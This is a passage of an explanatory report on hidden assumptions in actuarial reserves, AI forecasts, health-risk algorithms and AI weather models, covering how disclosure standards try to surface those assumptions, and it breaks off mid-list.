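# Hidden assumptions in AI-generated forecasts and risk models, and how they are overseen

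## Models, estimates and the people who answer for them

A hidden assumption is one that affects a forecast or risk estimate but that the person using the estimate cannot see or find. Anyone who makes a forecast has to decide which past data to use, which method to apply and how far the future will resemble the past, yet users usually receive the result as a single number. Insurers, banks and the authorities that oversee them have spent decades developing practices to keep these decisions visible. They expect the people who make estimates to state their assumptions, test how much each one matters, submit the work to review and compare it with what later happened. AI systems now produce some of these estimates, and the newest systems also make many of the decisions behind them. Practices designed for human professionals may not work when AI systems make those decisions. Insurance is a useful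 field to examine because actuaries have documented their methods in great detail.

### What goes into a model

A model is a quantitative method that turns data and assumptions into an estimate. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, the US professional standard on modeling since October 2020, divides a model into three components. One brings in the data and assumptions, one processes them, and one translates the output into useful business information.

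Data are the facts that go into a model or guide the choice of what goes in, such as claim records or survey answers. The Actuarial Standards Board also counts the output of other models as data, so a figure that looks like a fact may be an earlier estimate with its own assumptions. A parameter is a value inside the model's formulas, such as the average of a probability distribution or the weight on a variable.

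An assumption is something a model takes as given that its data do not establish, such as that claimants will keep settling at the same speed as in the past. The Board uses the word only for explicit inputs, which excludes much of what a model depends on. A judgment is a choice between defensible options when data and rules do not determine the answer. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US bank regulators issued jointly in April 2026, describes model development as "not purely a technical exercise" because the developer's judgment influences the design, inputs, assumptions and method.

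### Actuaries, validators and supervisors

An actuary estimates the cost of uncertain future events, mostly for insurers and pension funds. One of the main tasks is to estimate the reserve, the money an insurer sets aside for claims it has yet to pay. *Estimating Unpaid Claims Using Basic Techniques* (Friedland, 2010) explains that a manufacturer knows fairly soon what its goods cost to make, while an insurer may not know the cost of a policy for years or even decades. The insurer has to publish accounts in the meantime. If the reserve is too low, the business looks more profitable than it is. The insurer may then cut its prices, win customers at rates that cannot cover their claims, and become insolvent. A reserve that is too high makes the business look less profitable than it is, so the insurer raises prices unnecessarily and loses customers.

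Many countries therefore require a named actuary to vouch for the figure. In the United States, the requirement arose from a series of insolvencies, many involving inadequate reserves. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organization of state insurance regulators, responded in the mid-1970s by recommending that insurers file an opinion on their reserves with their annual statements. Since 1990 it has required most property and casualty insurers to obtain an opinion from a qualified actuary on whether their reserves are reasonable. The actuary is called the "appointed actuary" because the insurer's board makes the appointment.

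A model validator checks whether models built by other people are sensibly designed, compares their output with real outcomes, and watches for signs that they have stopped performing as expected. Validators need skill, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organization to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve and other regulators call critical review by such people "effective challenge."

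Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee insurers or banks, depend on the insurer's own accounts. Friedland warns that if a struggling company hides its condition with inadequate reserves, the supervisor may step in too late to help. *Who Signs the Opinion?* (2026), a paper on AI in actuarial work, describes the actuary's signature as a substitute for checking. Policyholders and supervisors cannot verify the reserve themselves, so they rely on a professional who can lose the right to practice for getting it wrong through negligence or bad faith.

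### One reserve, worked out several ways

Suppose an insurer collected 100 million in premiums for one year of liability policies. It has so far paid 40 million in claims for accidents in that year. Some claimants are still in treatment and others are in court. How much does the insurer still have to pay?

An actuary using the chain-ladder method, or development technique, projects total claims from how claims grew in earlier years. The actuary arranges past claims in a triangle, with a row for each accident year and a column for each age (12 months, 24 months and so on). Dividing each figure by the one before it in the same row gives a growth factor. In Friedland's data for US private car insurance, for example, reported claims from 1998 accidents grew by a factor of 1.166 between 12 and 24 months. The actuary averages the factors in each column, selects one for each step, and multiplies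 the selected factors together.

Selecting a factor already involves judgment. In the car insurance data, the average factor for the step from 12 to 24 months is 1.168 over the latest five years and 1.164 over the latest three. Averaging over more years gives a more stable factor but responds more slowly to recent changes. Friedland selects 1.164, but notes that actuaries who bring their own experience to the same data typically select different factors, and that the differences are sometimes large.

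Suppose the selected factors in the example multiply to 1.50. This development factor projects the claims to the oldest age in the data. Some claims take longer than that to settle, and in medical liability and workers' compensation they can take more than fifteen years. The actuary also applies a tail factor, here 1.05, to account for growth beyond the data.

Total factor = 1.50 × 1.05 = 1.575

Total claims = 40 million × 1.575 = 63.0 million

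Unpaid claims = 63.0 million − 40 million = 23.0 million

The insurer's triangle ends too early to provide the tail factor, so actuaries borrow one from industry figures, or fit a curve to the factors they have and extend it. Both methods depend on the past being a guide to the distant future. Friedland quotes a 1978 warning by Joseph Thorne that the tail in workers' compensation may grow as more claimants receive unlimited medical benefits, or shrink as settlement practices for lump sums change. An actuary who takes the first possibility more seriously might choose a tail factor of 1.10, which raises the total factor to 1.65, total claims to 66.0 million and unpaid claims to 26.0 million. Total claims rise by less than 5 percent but the reserve rises by 13 percent, because 40 million has already been paid and the whole increase falls on the unpaid part.

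The chain ladder has a known weakness in recent accident years, where the factors are large. One unusually big early claim gets multiplied along with everything else. In 1972 Bornhuetter and Ferguson, in *The Actuary and IBNR*, described an alternative for such cases (the initials stand for "incurred but not reported"). The actuary starts from expected claims, which are the premium times an expected loss ratio, the share of premium that the insurer expects to pay out. The development and tail factors serve only to work out what portion of those claims is still to come:

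Unpaid claims = expected claims × (1 − 1 / total factor)

With a total factor of 1.575, the insurer has paid 1/1.575, or 63.5 percent, of the eventual total, and 36.5 percent remains. At an expected loss ratio of 70 percent, expected claims are 70 million and unpaid claims are 25.6 million. The higher tail raises the total factor to 1.650, which leaves 39.4 percent, or 27.6 million, unpaid. If the expected loss ratio is 75 percent, unpaid claims are 27.4 million, or 29.5 million with the higher tail. A worked example by Bornhuetter and Ferguson happens to have the same 1.650 factor and 39.4 percent remaining, but for reported rather than paid claims.

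| Unpaid claims, in millions | Tail factor 1.05 | Tail factor 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain ladder | 23.0 | 26.0 |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, 70% expected loss ratio | 25.6 | 27.6 |
| Bornhuetter-Ferguson, 75% expected loss ratio | 27.4 | 29.5 |

An actuary who uses the chain ladder assumes that because payments have been low so far, later payments will be low too. One who uses Bornhuetter-Ferguson assumes that the 40 million paid so far is no evidence of how much is still to come. Neither can tell from the 40 million alone whether there were fewer bad accidents that year or the claims department was short of staff and paid slowly. If there were fewer bad accidents, the chain ladder is probably nearer the truth, but if the department paid slowly, the chain ladder's estimate is too low.

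The expected loss ratio can hide a different kind of choice, which is how cautious to be. Bornhuetter and Ferguson advise actuaries who cannot select the ratio with much accuracy to use a high one, because they think it is better to err on the side of caution, though not so far as to cause trouble with the tax authorities. An actuary might therefore use 75 percent because they expect heavy claims or because they want a safe margin, and the reserve is 27.4 million either way.

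An actuary could defend any of the six figures, although the highest is more than a quarter above the lowest. The accounts show only one of them, so a reader who sees 25.6 million cannot tell which method or tail factor the actuary used, or that another competent actuary might have arrived at 29.5 million.

The choice of data can matter even more than these choices. chainladder-python's *Bornhuetter-Ferguson Technique*, from the documentation for an open-source reserving package, recomputes a textbook case from Friedland about a car insurer whose operations had changed. For accidents in 2005, the same method estimates unpaid claims at 39.1 million from the reported figures and 54.3 million from the paid figures. This case is extreme because the changes had made the insurer's past a poor guide. In data for the whole US private car insurance industry, the two estimates for the same accident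 year differ by less than 5 percent.

### Three ways AI enters

The oldest way is through a fitted statistical model. An algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce the outcomes of past cases. A credit score, for example, combines a borrower's repayment history, debts and other facts into a number that tracks the chance of default. People still pose the question, prepare the data, choose the type of model and write up the result, but nobody sets each weight by hand. Actuaries now use such models in pricing, claims and fraud detection, according to the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2025).

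A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers in text, can also state a probability directly. The user supplies a question, a date and a rule for deciding the answer, for example whether a hurricane season will bring more than twenty named storms by the end of November. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), the chance that the event Z happens given the information I available before the outcome. The simplest systems answer from a single prompt, so a reviewer has no loss triangle or tail factor to ask about. More elaborate ones retrieve news, run calculations and revise the forecast several times before giving a number. Researchers use live benchmarks to compare these systems with human experts and with prediction markets, where people bet on events.

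An AI analyst is an LLM with tools that carries out a whole analysis, from data to written conclusion. *Who Signs the Opinion?* gives the example of a system told to review the reserves of a motor insurance portfolio. The system breaks the task into steps, runs the calculations, evaluates the intermediate results, repeats steps where necessary and returns a finished report. It also selects the development factors and chooses between the chain-ladder and Bornhuetter-Ferguson results. Insurers already deploy such systems, according to the paper, whose author runs AI tools for reserving and pricing in production. The paper does not claim to have systematic evidence, and it is hard to tell how common these systems are. In *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*, Ingram cites a survey from the summer of 2025 in which about 80 percent of the actuaries who responded used AI, but most of them for under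 five hours a week. That sounds more like help with drafting and code than whole analyses, though the survey is more than a year old.

More cautious designs keep the actuary more involved in the work. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026) proposes agents that would run several reserving methods, draft explanations of why the results had moved, and flag assumptions that depart from earlier memos. The actuary would still draw the conclusion. A July 2026 benchmark of actuarial skills, *INS-ActBench* (2026), gave some reason for this caution. Commercial LLMs scored higher than human actuaries on standardized knowledge but lower on case analysis and practical work with tools. LLMs have improved quickly since then, and the gap may be smaller now. Company rules have been slower to change. In *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*,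 Rosanes (2026) reports that an exploratory study by MIT and the Society of Actuaries found that generative AI is straining governance frameworks meant for deterministic models, where the same input always gives the same output.

Some actuaries expect AI to make their judgment more valuable. *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026), an essay in the professional magazine *The Actuary*, describes a division of labor in which AI makes the predictions while the actuary frames the problem, interprets the output and remains accountable for the decision. This division works well for a credit score or a pricing model but badly for an AI analyst, which also chooses the tail factor, selects the method and words the conclusion, all judgments that earlier software left to the actuary. The actuary who signs the finished report now has to find those choices in it before deciding whether to agree with them.

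## What counts as an assumption, and how one becomes hidden

An assumption is something a model takes as given but its data do not establish. A reviewer can identify one in a finished estimate by asking whether the estimate would be unreliable if the thing were false, and whether the same data could still have occurred. If the answer to both is yes, it is an assumption. In the reserve example, the chain ladder is reliable only if the insurer paid claims at its usual speed, and the 40 million paid so far is not enough to establish that.

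Statisticians sometimes write such assumptions out in full. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, do this for child welfare, where staff decide which reports of possible neglect to follow up. The staff want to know the risk to a child if nobody steps in. Zhang and Coston write this as E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with recorded features X. The records show that outcome only for children whom staff left alone (T = 0), so the analyst relies on two equalities:

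E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0]

The right-hand equality just means that when staff did not intervene, a child's recorded outcome Y is the outcome without intervention. The left-hand equality holds only if, among children with the same recorded features, those who got help would have fared the same on average without it as those who got none. This may be false if a caseworker heard fear in a caller's voice and acted on it, but an analyst could not tell from the records, even with more of the same kind. The method also requires that staff did not intervene for some children with each combination of features, which an analyst can largely check by counting.

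The Federal Reserve guidance tells validators to look at modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and data selection, but does not define these terms. In the reserve example, the 40 million is data, which an auditor can check against payment records. The tail factor of 1.05 is a parameter, and the belief that claims will grow by another 5 percent after the data end is the assumption behind it. Using the chain ladder is a method choice, which is neither true nor false but brings in the assumption that payment patterns are stable. A value judgment ranks outcomes, and evidence about claims cannot refute it. An example is treating a reserve that is too low as worse than one that is too high by the same amount.

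### Borderline cases

Suppose a reserving package averages growth factors over all available years unless the user changes a default setting. The setting is a parameter, but a user who leaves it alone also assumes that the oldest years still resemble the present, even if they never knew the setting existed. Some defaults also contain a value judgment. Many statistical tests use a 5 percent significance level, which means accepting a false alarm in one out of twenty cases where there is nothing to find. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) quotes a textbook that describes the usual levels as established "without any rigid theoretical justification."

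An analyst who drops an outlier, a data point far from the rest, is making a method choice and assuming that the point does not belong to whatever they want to estimate. An actuary who removes one enormous claim assumes that no future claim will be like it. Researchers can leave out whole regions in the same way. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that they excluded Antarctica from their test because some AI models behaved aberrantly there. In a later test, *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) adopted the same exclusion and cited the earlier paper, but did not repeat the reason. Someone who read only the second paper would not know that the exclusion had anything to do with how AI models perform.

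A model's training cut-off date, the point at which its training data end, is a fact about the model. Someone who uses the model for a later period assumes that the relationships in the data still hold. The cut-off date can also affect comparisons between models. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems on the weather of 2022. The systems' training data ended between 2018 and 2021, but the researchers measured all four against the same local records for 1979 to 2021. A given heatwave could therefore lie further beyond the training data of one system than of another. The researchers point this out and therefore do not credit any system's lead to its design alone.

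### Unstated, unmeasured and inherited assumptions

An assumption can become hidden simply because nobody writes it down. If a reviewer asks, the model's maker can usually explain a choice they remember making. A choice they never noticed is harder to recover, though the code or settings may still show it. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He thought it would be even more interesting to know whether they had consciously asked themselves that question at all.

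An assumption can also appear in a report without any sign of how much it affects the result. A reader who learns that the tail factor was 1.05 cannot tell that 1.10 would have raised the reserve by 13 percent. The model's maker can easily show this by rerunning the model with the higher factor.

Other assumptions come with the data. Patients who receive intensive care often do better because of it, so they look like low-risk patients in the records. Training a model on those records builds in the assumption that the care will continue, and the model may give low risk scores to people who depend on that care. Zhang and Coston describe child welfare models with this fault, and found that LLMs often build it into new models unless the prompt includes a warning about it. Whether the maker could reveal such an assumption depends on how well they know the history of the data. A hospital can ask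 its doctors how they chose whom to treat, but a company that bought the records may have nobody to ask.

### Predicting cost instead of need

An assumption can also enter through the choice of target quantity, which is what an estimate should measure. Many US health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because the programs are expensive, health systems use commercial algorithms to choose the patients, and by industry estimates they apply them to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm of this kind. They had access to its inputs, its scores and what it predicted, and they compared the scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

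The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Using the score this way assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. It also assumes that the patients with the highest predicted costs have the greatest needs, which the evidence contradicted.

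| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the next year, top 5 percent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score R was calibrated across race for an outcome Y, meaning that E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]. This roughly held when Y was cost but not when Y was illness. At the threshold, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic conditions than White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients. The researchers suggest that this gap reflects barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors treat Black patients. They also simulated admitting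 sicker Black patients ahead of healthier White ones until the gap in health closed, which raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The manufacturer could have disclosed the algorithm's target in one sentence, but the usual accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. A Society of Actuaries evaluation of the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, judged accuracy by how well each predicted cost. An algorithm can predict cost very well and still rank patients badly by need.

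The manufacturer had reasons for its choice, since one aim of these programs is to save money, but other targets were just as defensible. The researchers trained three new models in the same way to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other two targets reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the total cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic conditions model.

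Review by doctors made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

AI weather models learn from past weather how the atmosphere changes over time. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather since 1979 that combines observations with a physics-based model. Traditional forecasts solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere, and those equations don't treat record-breaking weather differently from any other weather. An AI model might learn to treat the extremes in its data as a limit. That limit wouldn't be visible in the code because it would be spread across millions of learned weights.

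Zhang and colleagues looked for a hidden assumption by testing three leading AI models on the weather of 2020 against the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. They counted a heat record whenever a location was hotter than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017, which gave 162,751 cases. Most of the AI models were more accurate across all weather, but the physics-based forecast was better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had what the researchers call an "implicit (soft) cap."

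In October 2026 two groups offered another explanation. The three AI models each give a single forecast, and developers often train such models to minimize the average squared error. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that this makes the target the mean of all possible outcomes. Training on the average absolute error makes it the median instead. The physics-based forecast is one possible course of the weather, which can reach extremes that a mean or median smooths away.

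Suppose the possible temperatures on certain days follow a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The best single forecast is 38°C, whether judged by squared or absolute error. On the days that turn out hotter than 40°C, the average temperature is about 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1 degrees too low on average. On the days hotter than 42°C, it is 4.7 degrees too low on average. The error grows as the event gets more extreme, even though the forecast has no cap.

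Because selecting days by their outcome can distort a comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested cases where the forecasts themselves exceeded the record. The physics-based forecast still did better. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test on heat records that both kinds of model had correctly forecast, and found that the ranking depended on which dataset they treated as the truth.

A fairer comparison uses models that forecast a range of outcomes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues compared two such AI models with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts. Between 39 and 45 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. The figure for the AI models was between 9 and 21 percent. A standard statistical correction reduced the ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16 percent, although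 the AI models still gave better probabilities overall.

The evidence is thinner for the most extreme events. Van Velthoven and colleagues used a score that penalizes both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts made two days ahead, their four AI systems beat the ensemble by 18 to 34 percent at the old heat record and by 55 to 62 percent at a threshold far above it. But only 28 observations passed the higher threshold, and the gain came almost entirely from giving less probability to extremes that did not happen. On the 28 that did, one of the leading AI systems scored 17.9 percent worse than the ensemble. Results for wind were mixed.

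Researchers state which dataset they treat as the truth, but readers cannot see how that assumption affects the results. ERA5 has 622,799 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the European Centre's own analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models clearly beat the ensemble when Wessel and colleagues used the Centre's analysis as the truth, but not consistently when they used ERA5. They then checked 5,778 weather stations, where the AI models again missed fewer records than the ensemble (50 to 52 percent, compared with 62 to 63 percent).

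The evidence of a learned limit is more direct for tropical cyclones. *Forecasting What Has Never Happened* (Nguyen and Orfanos, 2026), an essay for actuaries, describes experiments in which researchers removed all storms of Category 3 and above from an AI model's training data. The model then failed to forecast Category 5 storms. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the Atlantic, the model kept much of its ability to forecast them there because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Such a limit could be costly for an insurer. Wind damage rises roughly with the cube of wind speed, so a forecast of 45 meters per second when the true speed is 50 understates the damage by about 27 percent. The essay also concludes that AI models underestimate extremes in general, but it appeared before the October results, which weaken that conclusion for heat.

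A developer could not find this kind of assumption by reading the model, because no line of it gives a maximum wind speed. They would have to run experiments like these. Assumptions behind an LLM's stated probability are hard to find for the same reason, and asking the LLM for its reasons may not help, because its explanation may omit what influenced the answer.

### The argument from inductive risk

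Training on squared error also involves a value judgment. It treats a forecast that is two degrees too high as exactly as bad as one that is two degrees too low, although a city preparing for a heatwave might think the low forecast much worse. Some philosophers of science argue that a judgment of this kind enters whenever anyone accepts a conclusion on incomplete evidence. They call this the argument from inductive risk, and Rudner's version has four premises:

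1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Making value judgments is therefore part of a scientist's work. In Rudner's example, people rightly demand much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

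Decision theory can make the fourth premise exact. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, A the harm from wrongly accepting it and R the harm from wrongly rejecting it. Accepting has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × A is less than p × R, which means when

p > A / (A + R)

The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 99 percent if wrongly accepting is 99 times worse. Similar reasoning applies to amounts, so an insurer that considers each million of shortfall three times as harmful as each million of surplus should hold a reserve that has a 75 percent chance of being enough.

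Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects the first premise. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to children, and a vet to pet monkeys. The doctor needs more certainty than the vet, so no single decision to accept or reject the batch suits both. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey concludes that the scientist should report the probability that the batch is safe and let each user weigh the consequences. A modeler who followed this advice would publish the chance that each possible reserve is enough and let the insurer choose the safety margin.

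Rudner had already answered this. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he considered Rudner's point one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, and admitted that those difficulties might be fatal to it.

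Later philosophers looked at the choices researchers make before they arrive at a probability. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) uses studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error matter throughout the research, including in the choice of method, the description of the data and the interpretation of results. For instance, dropping an outlier risks missing a real danger, while keeping it risks a false alarm. That choice changes the probability that Jeffrey would have the researcher report.

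Winsberg has made a related argument about climate models, which many people build over many years. Their choices reflect which predictions they most wanted to get right and which errors they most wanted to avoid. The effects of these choices accumulate until nobody can trace them, so nobody can separate them from the final probabilities. Winsberg (2024) later observes in *Managing Values in Science* that many proposals for handling values assume scientists can identify the values in their work and report them to policymakers. If the argument about climate models is right, scientists may not know which values to report.

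Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. In *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, Ward and Creel are unconvinced by a similar defense, that scientists can keep values out by qualifying their claims.

For forecasts, Jeffrey's advice removes one value judgment, the choice of how much certainty is enough. An ensemble weather forecast follows this advice by giving probabilities that a city and a farmer can use for different decisions. But someone still chose the training data, the measure of error and the dataset that counts as the truth, perhaps on purely technical grounds. Rudner's argument shows that the consequences of error bear on such choices, though he was careful not to claim that scientists always have those consequences in mind. He wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make and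 might have made. An actuary who picked a 75 percent loss ratio for safety can state that judgment in a sentence, but the builders of a large climate model could not fully state theirs.

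## Stating assumptions: what actuaries must disclose and what AI systems leave out

Actuaries must state their important assumptions to the people who rely on their work. In the United States, the main rules are in two Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs) from the Actuarial Standards Board. *Actuarial Communications* (ASOP No. 41, 2010) covers what actuaries tell clients, employers and other users. *Modeling* (ASOP No. 56) covers how they build, choose and use models.

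### What a report has to contain

Under ASOP No. 41, an actuary who wants someone to rely on a finding should complete an actuarial report, which can be one document or a set of emails and spreadsheets. The actuary should identify the methods, procedures, assumptions and data clearly enough that another actuary in the same field "could make an objective appraisal of the reasonableness of the actuary's work."

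In the reserve example, a report that gave only the total factor of 1.575 would probably fail this test, because another actuary could not separate the tail factor from the rest. Including the claims triangle, the selected factors and the tail factor of 1.05 would probably be enough to pass. The actuary should also consider what cautions about uncertainty to include, but no clause requires the actuary to disclose that 1.10 was also defensible or how much it would have raised the reserve.

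For models, ASOP No. 56 also requires the actuary to disclose the model's purpose, its material limitations and known weaknesses, and how far the work relies on experts or on models built by others. The actuary must also disclose material inconsistencies between assumptions and any unreasonable result from combining them. The Actuarial Standards Board warns that assumptions can look reasonable individually and still produce an unreasonable total if several push it in the same direction. In the Bornhuetter-Ferguson example, the higher tail factor adds 2.0 million to the reserve and the higher loss ratio adds 1.8 million. Together they add 3.9 million, or 15 percent.

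Some assumptions can stay hidden even if the actuary follows these rules. A default setting that nobody changed may not count as an explicit input, and so may not count as an assumption under ASOP No. 56. The actuary has to disclose only the weaknesses and inconsistencies they know about. The Board deleted a section on safety margins from the final version because the guidance was not clear enough, so ASOP No. 56 has no specific rule about disclosing that a 75 percent loss ratio includes a margin for caution. The standard also does not require anyone to disclose confidential information, which may include the inner workings of a vendor's model.

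### Assumptions chosen by someone else

Suppose the insurer's finance director tells the actuary to use a tail factor of 1.05. The disclosures required in the report depend on what the actuary thinks of that figure. The Actuarial Standards Board proposed stricter rules in the second draft of its revised *Actuarial Communications*, a draft it approved in October 2024.

| Who chose the assumption | Disclosure under the 2010 standard | Disclosure under the 2024 draft |
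|---|---|---|
| The law prescribes it | The law, the assumption, and that the report follows the law | The same |
| Another party, and the actuary sees no significant conflict with a reasonable choice | None | The assumption, who set it and why, how far the actuary reviewed it, and a statement that it is reasonable or does not significantly conflict |
| Another party, and the actuary sees a significant conflict | The assumption, who set it and why, and the conflict | Also the extent of the review, how the assumption conflicts, why the actuary still used it, and whether users can rely on the results |
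| Another party, and the actuary could not judge it | The assumption, who set it and why, and that the actuary could not judge it | Also the extent of the review, why the actuary could not judge it, and whether users can rely on the results |

An actuary can use an assumption they disagree with, provided they disclose the disagreement in the report. When the law prescribes an assumption, the actuary does not have to give an opinion on it unless another standard requires one.

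The actuary who issues a report is responsible for each assumption in it unless the report names someone else as responsible. An actuary who thinks 1.10 is the better tail factor, but does not think 1.05 conflicts significantly with a reasonable choice, can use 1.05 without mentioning the finance director, and readers will assume it was the actuary's own choice. The 2024 draft would not entirely prevent this, because its longer disclosures apply only when the actuary disclaims responsibility for the assumption.

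Actuaries can also divide responsibility among themselves. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026), from three pension committees, gives the example of an employer that has promised to pay retirees' medical costs. A healthcare actuary may take responsibility for the assumptions about claims and medical inflation, while a retirement actuary is responsible for the rest.

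### Who receives the disclosure

Actuaries owe these disclosures to "intended users," the people they identify as able to rely on the work. ASOP No. 41 does not require actuaries to communicate with anyone else. Policyholders may depend on an insurer's reserve for decades without being intended users of the actuarial report supporting it.

The 2024 draft would let actuaries omit some disclosures from a report if they judge that intended users will be adequately informed without them. Kent (2026), writing for the casualty council of the American Academy of Actuaries, called the third draft's approach to omissions a "slippery slope." Regulators, auditors and examiners may need the information even when they are not intended users. Kent accepts that actuaries need not recite every disclosure when talking to well-informed executives, but wants the full report to contain them all. Kent also asked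 for guidance on how to judge whether another actuary could appraise the work, because "reasonableness is in the eye of the beholder."

The American Academy of Actuaries' health council was more concerned that actuaries would have too many obligations to too many people. It proposed limiting intended users to the "primary audience," so that an actuary would have no obligation to, for example, a researcher who later found the report useful (American Academy of Actuaries, 2026). Regulators would still count as intended users of any work that supports a regulatory filing.

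The Actuarial Standards Board has not finished revising ASOP No. 41. It announced that the third draft expands the discussion of disclosures, and took comments until June 1, 2026. *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision (Third exposure draft)* (2026) contains 21 letters. In late June the board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still included the third draft, and the Actuarial Standards Board (2026) scheduled its next meetings for September and early December. New standards normally take effect four months after adoption, so the 2010 version still applies to work done in early December 2026.

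### British and international rules

The UK's general rule is Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100), issued by the Financial Reporting Council. The current version took effect in July 2023. It aims to let users place a high degree of reliance on actuarial information and requires that information to be based on transparent assumptions. TAS 100 also covers judgment separately, requiring actuaries to communicate their material judgments to users. This is broader than ASOP No. 56, which focuses on explicit inputs. For instance, choosing the chain ladder over Bornhuetter-Ferguson is a material judgment if it moves the reserve by several million, even though neither model has an input that records the choice.

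The International Actuarial Association publishes International Standard of Actuarial Practice 1 (ISAP 1) as a model for national associations. It binds actuaries only if their association adopts it or they state that they have followed it. Much like ASOP No. 41, it requires actuaries to disclose any assumption chosen by someone else that conflicts with what they consider appropriate or that they could not judge.

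### Long-term care insurance

In US long-term care insurance, actuaries stated a crucial assumption, and it still caused enormous losses. This insurance pays for nursing homes and home care when people can no longer look after themselves. From the 1980s, insurers sold millions of policies, often to people who would not make a claim for decades. A policy lapses when its holder stops paying premiums. The insurer usually keeps the premiums already paid and owes nothing further, so an insurer that expects many lapses can charge everyone less.

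Insurers had little experience with the product, and their actuaries borrowed lapse rates from other kinds of insurance. They commonly assumed that about 5 percent of policyholders would drop out each year after the first few years. The true figure was closer to 1 percent. If deaths are ignored, the share of policies left after n years is (1 − lapse rate)ⁿ. After 20 years this gives:

At 5 percent: 0.95²⁰ = 0.36

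At 1 percent: 0.99²⁰ = 0.82

The insurer would have 2.3 times as many policyholders as it had planned for, just as they reached the age when people need care. After 30 years it would have 3.4 times as many.

Insurers generally disclosed their lapse assumptions to state regulators in the actuarial memorandum supporting each set of premiums. Buyers learned that their premiums could rise, but usually not that the premiums depended on other people dropping their policies. Regulators could see the assumed lapse rate but had no better data to challenge it with. Their main test was a minimum loss ratio, typically 60 percent, meant to stop insurers from charging too much. Overestimating lapses made premiums too low, and the test was not designed to catch that.

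In 2000 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners changed its model regulation to require actuaries to certify that premiums were sufficient even under moderately adverse conditions, and to require insurers to tell buyers about past premium increases. By then insurers had sold many of the policies.

Besides misjudging lapses, insurers did not expect interest rates to fall or claims to cost as much as they did. Many raised premiums steeply. Penn Treaty, a long-term care insurer, went into liquidation in 2017 with about 76,000 policyholders. General Electric, which had reinsured long-term care policies, announced a $6.2 billion charge in January 2018 and planned to put $15 billion into its insurance business over seven years. In 2020 it paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges, some of which concerned its power business. The Commission found that General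 Electric had lowered its estimates of future long-term care claims without telling investors how uncertain those estimates were.

Unlike the investors' case, the original lapse assumption did not involve a failure to disclose, and better compliance with today's standards might not have changed it. When an insurer lacks relevant experience of its own, ASOP No. 56 recommends that the actuary consider experience from elsewhere and adjust it to fit, which is roughly what actuaries who borrowed lapse rates were doing.

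### What disclosure depends on

Disclosure protects users of an estimate only if four premises hold:

1. The maker of the estimate knows the assumption.
2. The maker can state it.
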